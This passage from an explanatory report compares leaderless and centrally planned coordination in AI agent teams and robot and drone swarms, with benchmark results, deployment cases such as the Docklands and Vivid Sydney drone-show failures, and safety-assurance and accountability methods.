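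Deliberately making agents different can help, as Hunt proposed for robots. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested leaderless groups of nine agents. The agents saw the same record of earlier results, and each decided whether to request a resource called A. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of a possible eight jobs without any extra information, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number.

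The numbers contained no information about the resource. Over all groups, Sol agents requested A almost equally often whether the agents in a group received the same number or different ones. But a shared number pushed the agents in a group towards the same request, while different numbers produced a useful mix of requests within each group. The method also worked with Gemini agents, but Haiku agents always requested A, whatever their number.

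Marks left in the environment also have a close equivalent in notes kept in a shared file. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in a simulated clinic where every patient had a separate agent. The clinic was full, so an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. All the agents could read and edit the patients' notes and the calendar. With Opus 5, teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could use only these records and in 69.5% when they could also exchange messages. For most of the other models, messages made no clear difference or made results worse. A note stays in the patient's record for the next agent to find, but a message may reach an agent that does not need it.

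But in 57% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed when the facts had arrived in pieces, the agent dealing with the patient had all the facts and still did not book the appointment. Clearer instructions helped most, including rules to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives. They raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The coordinator seems not to have had these instructions, so the comparison probably favours the team.

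A leaderless group can do well when its members' tasks do not depend on one another. Anthropic's researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that the separate agents had to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that can afford both would benefit from using both. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaws, although nobody had assigned them roles.

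Language models coordinate physical actions less well without a central planner. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested them on tasks that required two to four simulated machines to work together. A central planner with everyone's information succeeded 48.0% of the time. Separate agents succeeded 39.6% of the time with messages and 36.7% without, so messages closed only about a quarter of the gap with the central planner. Success also fell as teams grew, although GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 4.8 remained fairly steady. Teams of four are much smaller than swarms, so the results do not show how these models would manage the warehouse's 20 robots.

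### The 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof

The largest well-known team of agents had a task that suited parallel work. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains part of how the company organised the work.

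OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. It gave the groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to prove that it can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

OpenAI changed this arrangement as results came in. A group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. One group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof some 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

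Keeping the groups apart resembles limiting the range of a robot's radio, because an early mistake in one group could not immediately spread to the rest. But OpenAI chose the problems, moved agents between them and decided when groups would share ideas, so the system was not a leaderless swarm. OpenAI has not published how the 10,000 agents divided the work within their group.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

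Proving a theorem is an unusually good task for such a team, because thousands of attempts can fail as long as one succeeds, and a computer can check the successful one. Merging 10,000 changes into a single program would be very different. OpenAI did not run the same number of agents without letting them message each other, so the result does not show how much communication contributed.

### What coordination costs

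A team may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computation. *AgentRadio* (2026) tested this with four coding agents running on Opus 4.6 that automatically received updates on one another's work. The team completed 62.1% of its tasks at $19.45 per task, about six times what a single agent cost. A single agent given six attempts at each task, with the best one kept, completed 37.9% at $17.76 per task. Most of the team's advantage therefore came from coordination. But a single agent running on the newer Opus 4.8 completed 57.2%, so a company could get most of the same gain by changing models.

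Structure can also reduce the number of tokens a team uses. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, a single agent used 3.4 million tokens per run and fully met 8.2% of the groups of requirements. An eight-member team with peer review used 45.2 million tokens and met 16.0%. A team with more structured decisions and enforced rules used 7.3 million and met 19.8%.

Discussion is harder to justify when the task is to answer a question. According to studies that *PACE* summarises, teams that discussed an answer until they agreed used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as a model that corrected itself, but were no more accurate. Debate also often did no better than a majority vote when both could generate the same amount of text.

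The warehouse company could apply these results to its own software. It should start with a single agent when changing a routing program whose parts depend closely on one another. An orchestrator with several workers makes sense for comparing offers from twenty suppliers, since each worker can read different documents. A leaderless group with a shared forum could search the company's programs for security flaws. If several agents write one program, the company should assign one of them to test the whole program and give it permission to change every part.

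One agent serving all departments is the safer choice for booking the loading doors. If outside suppliers insist on using their own agents, the company can publish an order of priority for the doors. Its booking system can also reject reservations from any agent with unread messages.

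## Where have swarm designs been put to work, and when do they hold up?

A single falling drone can hurt somebody, whereas OpenAI could tolerate thousands of failed attempts at a proof. Warehouses and public shows already use fleets of hundreds or thousands of machines, which people often call swarms. But in most of the largest fleets, a central program directs the machines or a designer has scripted their movements in advance, so their success is weak evidence for leaderless coordination.

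### Warehouse fleets

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 sites. Many of its robots descend from those of Kiva Systems, a company it bought in 2012. These drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. In Kiva's control system, which Peter Wurman and two colleagues described in 2008, a central job manager chose which robot should fetch which shelves, and a separate program for each robot planned its route. In July 2025 Amazon also announced DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating the fleet's movements, which the company expected to cut travel time by 10%.

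The buildings make central planning easier. Robots find their position by reading marks on the floor, fences keep most people out, and one company owns every machine. The planner rarely has to deal with something it has no information about, which is when local decisions would help most.

Robots can still collide when a central planner directs them. At Ocado, a British online grocer, a central program directs robots that run on top of a grid of storage bins. In July 2021, three of them collided at the company's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire.

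Researchers in Bristol have built a leaderless alternative. Their test site, DOTS, which Simon Jones and colleagues described in 2022, has 20 robots that find and retrieve cargo carriers, making their decisions on board. The longer-term aim is a swarm that a small shop could switch on without mapping the building or installing a planner. The robots can retrieve carriers in a purpose-built arena. A stockroom with customers' coats on the floor would be a harder test and would show how often the robots need rescuing.

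### Search underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge tested robots in conditions where a central planner would struggle. In the final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, eight teams sent robots into a course of tunnels, rooms and caves to find objects such as backpacks. A find counted only if the team reported the object's position to within five metres. Rock blocked radio signals, and only one human supervisor per team could communicate with the robots.

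The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, tied on 23 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. Their robots could explore without instructions and pass on their findings when they regained contact. Robots also dropped radio relays to extend the network. CSIRO's robots auctioned exploration tasks among themselves, but the supervisor could still redirect them.

The results support letting robots make decisions locally where contact is unreliable. The teams were too small to show how many robots one person could supervise this way. They were also not pure swarms, because the supervisor and the shared map at the base were useful whenever the network reached them.

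### Combat drones and army trials

Public evidence on military swarms comes largely from the companies that sell them. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. They develop such systems themselves, so this is a maker's claim. In their description, the software uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to work out which one is best placed to continue a mission. One operator supervises several drones, confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

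The number of missions does not show how well the drones coordinate, because Fink and Westlake do not state how many drones flew on a typical mission, how many missions succeeded, or how often a person had to take over. A mission with two drones would count the same as one with twenty. They say that Ukrainian units have their own thresholds for deciding when information is reliable enough to act on, many of them specific to one unit or system. A drone crew trained in one unit might therefore misjudge what another unit's software needs.

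Trials elsewhere are smaller than the word "swarm" may suggest. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, report that a British programme tested competing companies' software and gave the army an eight-drone test bed. The company Auterion has demonstrated aircraft from different makers flying under shared mission software. DARPA's OFFSET exercise, with one commander and about 100 robots, remains unusually well documented. According to Borghoff and colleagues, public descriptions of the newer systems offer little evidence of an independent safeguard that could block a dangerous command if somebody took over the mission software.

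### Drone light shows

Light shows have flown more drones at once than any of these trials. A show over New York Harbor in September 2026 used 2,977 drones to form the Twin Towers, according to International Business Times' *2,977 Drones Rebuild Twin Towers Over New York Harbor* (2026). Designers draw the images first, and software then calculates a flight path for each drone. According to Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?*, drones also share data with their neighbours and use cameras and proximity sensors to avoid collisions.

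The best-documented system is a swarm of 500 drones, 427 of which fell into the harbour at Docklands in Melbourne in July 2023. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined the accident in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. Each drone followed its own list of timed positions, about 1.5 metres from its nearest neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them, so the drones stayed apart only as long as each kept to its list. One laptop monitored and commanded all of them over Wi-Fi.

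The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 15.6 knots. The pilot had measured gusts of 12 to 14 knots, but only at ground level. Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, 45 drones reported that they were out of position, and another 78 did the same over the next 30 seconds. The script nevertheless sent the fleet out over the water, where the wind was more than twice the limit. Drones began to collide. The pilot ordered them all to hold position, but the laptop then lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds.

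The system had information that could have prevented most of this. Its software estimated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speed and showed the highest value in a corner of the screen. A software update had added this display, but neither pilot knew about it, and it gave no alarm. The script also had no rule to stop the fleet from leaving the launch area if many drones were already out of position.

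Scripts can also fail before take-off. At a 500-drone show in Orlando in December 2024, a falling drone hit a child in the face and chest and caused serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. According to DroneXL's (2025) summary of the preliminary findings, several drones had not received a file with essential flight information, and the whole show was turned seven degrees from its intended position. If a show turns about its launch point, a seven-degree error moves a drone that is 100 metres from that point by about 12 metres. A drone can then follow its script accurately and still be much too close to the audience.

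### The Vivid Sydney failure

On Monday 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off for the 7:30 p.m. performance of *Star-Bound* at Cockle Bay, part of the Vivid Sydney festival. The festival had planned 22 performances over 11 nights, according to the NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*. The drones had formed a double helix when some began to drift out of formation and fall. Eighty-nine came down, and Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 landed in the water and six on nearby boardwalks and a bridge. The crew stopped the show, and the rest of the fleet landed safely, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026). Nobody was injured.

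The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", as SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* reports. The company said the change made some drones' positions less accurate, so they began emergency landings. Others reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, and shut down their motors. The fault had not appeared in tests, rehearsals or the checks just before take-off. Skymagic later spoke of outside interference, but said early signs did not point to foul play, according to Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*. The festival cancelled the next two nights, then replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

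The ATSB (2026) classed the event partly as a datalink occurrence. This fits the account given by Skymagic, the company that flew the drones, but the classification does not establish the cause. The ATSB expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. Until it publishes its conclusions, the explanation relies on Skymagic's account.

Accounts also differ on how close the drones came to the crowd. The organisers said that, to their knowledge, none landed outside the exclusion zone, the area kept clear of people. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* said that drones seemed to be well outside their flying zone and that one fell within metres of people. Both accounts could be true if the exclusion zone ended close to the crowd. A map of where the six drones landed would help settle this.

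If Skymagic is right about the cause, the failure shows that a fleet can depend on something central even when every drone carries its own script. The Docklands drones, for example, used a correction signal from a fixed receiver near the launch site, which reduced the error in satellite positioning from as much as several metres to centimetres. Without that signal, a drone's position estimate could be off by more than the 1.5 metres between it and its neighbour. Skymagic's drones may have used a different method, but the company's account likewise links the radio problem to a loss of accuracy.

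Having many drones gives little protection against a cause of failure they all share. If each of 1,000 drones had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a show would lose one drone on average, and losing 89 would be practically impossible. But radio interference and wind affect many drones at once, just as the San Francisco power cut affected many of Waymo's cars.

The two fail-safes protected people, in that nobody was hurt, but they protected the drones much less well, because a drone that lands immediately will sink if it is over a harbour. A response that suits one faulty drone can also be dangerous when many drones use it at once. The Docklands system could order a drone to return to the launch site, but recalling the whole fleet would probably have caused many collisions, since the drones could not detect one another. The pilot there had never dealt with more than one autopilot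 failure at a time and suddenly faced up to ten.

Drones that sensed their neighbours directly might have kept their distance after losing accurate positions, and could have landed in turn, starting with the lowest. They would need sensors that the interference did not affect, because radio messages between neighbours might also fail. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that regulators and companies focus on preventing failures and too little on what an aircraft does after one. The Vivid drones had a plan for failure, but an air taxi could not use it because it depended on the loss of the aircraft being acceptable.

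The table compares the main cases by who makes the decisions during operation.

| System | Scale | Who decides | Information shared | Operators | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | Over 1 million robots in total | Central software | Positions and jobs, sent to the planner | No comparable figure | Not covered here |
| Ocado, Erith | One large grid | Central software | Positions and commands | No comparable figure | Three robots collided and started a fire |
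| Subterranean Challenge | Small mixed teams | Each robot, with a supervisor who can redirect it | Maps and finds, when in contact | 1 per team | Robots lost radio contact |
| Bristol's DOTS | 20 robots | Each robot | Mostly what robots sense nearby | Researchers on site | Tested only in an arena |
| Swarmer in Ukraine (maker's claims) | Over 100,000 missions | Software divides tasks; a person confirms targets | Images, locations and payloads | 1 for several drones | No rates given |
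| Docklands show | 500 drones | Script | Position corrections; status sent to one laptop | 2 pilots, plus ground crew | 427 drones lost in strong wind |
| Vivid Sydney show | About 1,000 drones | Script | Not described in detail | Not stated | 89 drones lost after a radio problem |

### Why laboratory success may not carry over

A program tested in simulation can behave differently on real robots even if it contains no errors. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) describes public performances in which the same swarm code ran on small tabletop robots, drones and human-sized wheeled robots. In one behaviour, called Fireworks, the robots moved apart and came back together. One cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 seconds on the tabletop robots and 26.9 seconds on the drones.

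The code counted steps instead of seconds. The large robots and the drones both needed about 160 steps per cycle, but the large robots' controllers ran 21 steps a second and the drones' only 5.9. If two makers both programmed their warehouse robots to wait 50 steps before backing out of a blocked aisle, a robot running at 21 steps a second would wait 2.4 seconds, and one running at 5.9 would wait 8.5. A simulation with one common clock would not show this difference. The unequal waits could cause problems, or they could help because only one robot would back up at first.

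The main patterns still appeared. Robots of all three kinds moved outwards and inwards in Fireworks and circled in a second behaviour, although the difference between the two patterns was much weaker in the drones. Imran and colleagues recorded only three runs of each behaviour on each kind of robot, but that is enough to show that a swarm can work on real hardware even when its timing and movement change a lot. The 100 Kilobots that chose between two sites were also much slower than their model.

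Laboratory tests also leave out most of what makes a workplace difficult. In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) call finding rules for one group behaviour a puzzle, and finding a general method for designing such rules a problem. Work on both usually treats the swarm as a closed system. A swarm in the real world meets people, animals and other companies' machines, has to comply with regulations and must earn back its cost. They call designing for these conditions "a mess" because solving one part can make another worse. For example, a robot that learns from experience may cope better with a changing stockroom, but an inspector can no longer assume that it behaves as it did during the test.

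Setup and maintenance take more time as a fleet grows, no matter how the robots coordinate. At Docklands, two pilots and four helpers took about two hours to set out 500 drones for a ten-minute show. If each warehouse robot needs five minutes of cleaning and checks a day, 20 robots need 100 minutes of work a day and 500 need almost 42 hours. An hour-long experiment that starts with fully charged robots doesn't measure this work.

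Either design can be cheaper. Suppose the sensors and computer a robot needs to make its own decisions cost $300 per robot, while a central planner and its network cost $30,000. Local control is then cheaper below 100 robots and more expensive above. This is one reason a small shop might want an out-of-the-box swarm while Amazon uses central software. The comparison changes if robots need the same sensors anyway to avoid people, or if a central system saves labour by making the fleet easier to repair.

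### When does local control beat a central planner?

None of the deployments above tested both kinds of control on the same job, so they don't show whether a leaderless fleet would have coped with the wind at Docklands, or how the robots in the Subterranean Challenge would have done with perfect radio contact. Most direct comparisons come from simulations and software agents, and their results are mixed. In CoCoBench, a central planner with all the agents' information beat separate language-model agents at controlling simulated machines. In Lott and Honary's simulations, robots that each calculated a full plan from their own information kept working as messages were lost, but robots using a leaderless auction did not.

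Whether central control or local rules work better depends on how reliable the network is. Suppose the 20 warehouse robots move 130 boxes an hour under a central planner and 110 under local rules. If they stop whenever they lose contact with the planner, central control is better only when the link works more than 110/130, or about 85%, of the time. An ordinary warehouse network is far more reliable than that. If robots in a cave had contact 40% of the time, they would average 52 boxes an hour under the planner and still move 110 under local rules.

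The robots could also use the planner when they can reach it and local rules when they cannot. They would average 129.8 boxes an hour with a link that works 99% of the time and 118 with one that works 40% of the time, more than with either method alone. These figures assume that switching doesn't reduce output and that the local rules are compatible. If the robots from makers A and B each used their own maker's passing rules, every network failure would cause the aisle jam again.

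Local control should therefore do best when machines often lose contact, when conditions change faster than reports can reach a planner, and when a reasonably good choice is enough. Central control should do best when one owner has an accurate map and a reliable network, or when even a small clash could do serious harm. The two may perform about equally when jobs hardly affect one another, as with robots that search separate rooms. The evidence from deployments fits these expectations but does not test them, because companies chose each design to suit its conditions.

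### How to show that a swarm is safe before using it

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Edmund Hunt and Sabine Hauert, 2020) proposes a routine set of questions for developers to work through before a swarm leaves the laboratory. A checklist takes little effort to use and can reveal something that everybody has forgotten, but its value depends on keeping it up to date. The Docklands company's checklist called for the pilot to measure the wind every five minutes in the half-hour before a show "if the pilot has capacity". It did not specify where to take the readings, and the company had not updated it to match a newer plan for managing wind. The pilot had little spare capacity that evening because clients and managers kept interrupting.

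AERoS, a process that Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2023, asks for evidence as well as answers. It adapts an existing method for showing that machine-learning systems are safe, and applies it to emergent behaviour. Its developers used a swarm that runs a public cloakroom as their example. The work has six stages, which the warehouse company could follow like this:

1. **Scope.** The company describes the whole system: ten robots from each maker, two operators, the aisles and the people who walk through them.
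2. **Safety requirements.** It sets limits for single robots, such as a maximum speed near people, and for the group, such as no aisle blocked for more than a minute.
3. **Data.** It collects or generates test situations, including broken robots, lost messages and every mixture of A and B robots.
4. **Behaviour.** Engineers choose the rules that the robots will follow and record why they expect these to meet the requirements.
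5. **Verification.** They test the rules in simulation and on real robots, using situations that they did not use for the design.
6. **Deployment.** They install the swarm, check that the building matches their assumptions and keep measuring.

The second stage of the process adds the most. To meet a requirement about blocked aisles, somebody has to test the mixed fleet, and the jam between A and B robots would appear within minutes.

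Rare failures are harder to rule out, as with the drone flights around Dallas. To be 95% confident of fewer than one serious jam per 1,000 hours of work, the company needs about 3,000 hours without one. At ten hours a day, that takes 300 days. A simulation that runs 100 times faster than real time needs only 30 hours, but its result is unreliable if simulated robots wait 2.4 seconds where real ones wait 8.5. Engineers should first compare the simulation with short runs on real robots, and repeat the tests when either maker changes its software.

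### Checks during operation

No set of tests covers every situation, so a robot also needs protection while it works. In the design that Borghoff and colleagues tested, each vehicle has a safety board that uses only its own sensors. The board blocks a command if the vehicle is too close to an obstacle, tilts too far or has too little battery charge. It is meant to consist of analogue circuits, which an attacker cannot reprogram, but the tests, which used two drones and one ground vehicle, simulated the board in software.

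How well the safeguard worked depended on its position. In the first version, the board sent its verdict to the program that controlled the vehicle and relied on that program to obey. When the researchers made the program malicious, it ignored the verdict, and the board prevented no collisions. They then put an independent gate between the program and the autopilot that passed only approved commands. In the tests, this prevented every collision that a forged mission or a malicious program would have caused.

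The safety distance has to allow for braking. A simulated drone flying at 5 metres a second stopped about 4 metres after crossing the limit, so the researchers set the limit at 10 metres. A warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. Two such robots driving towards each other need 4 metres between them, plus the distance they cover before the brakes engage.

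Such a gate would stop robots A and B before they hit each other, but it would leave them facing each other in the aisle. If it measured distance in every direction, it would also stop robots that were about to pass safely, causing new jams. A safeguard on each machine can prevent collisions but may not keep the group working, so the company also needs a check on the whole fleet, such as an alarm when several robots in one aisle have not moved for 30 seconds. Methods for detecting faulty neighbours could help operators find the cause.

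### Who answers for the swarm?

Safety also depends on who has the authority to stop a swarm, and on whether that person has the time and information to do so. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that swarms need more than a human in the loop. People must be able to understand, challenge and answer for what the system does, from the design stage to the review after an accident. Otherwise blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine, whom researchers call the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

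Docklands shows that formal and practical authority can diverge. The pilot in command had the final say over the launch. The copilot was more senior, as the company's chief pilot, but did not have the regulator's approval to command a swarm. The copilot thought the wind was acceptable. The pilot pointed out that they had measured it only at ground level, but they launched without taking further readings, so neither had good information about the wind higher up.

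Beyond the pilot's decision, the ATSB found that the company had no procedure to check that pilots knew all the relevant functions of the software. It recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alarm. The company now requires two approved pilots at every show, sends up single drones to test the wind and has set several points at which the crew can call off a launch.

Longo also warns that early choices about a display can become routine. If the warehouse's screen shows operators only how many boxes each robot has moved, managers may come to judge operators by that number, and an operator who stops the fleet to investigate a near miss will look unproductive. The company could prevent this by deciding in advance who may stop the robots, recording the reason for each stop and not counting the lost time against anyone. It should also agree with makers A and B on who investigates a jam between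 their robots, because each can truthfully say that its own machines worked as designed.
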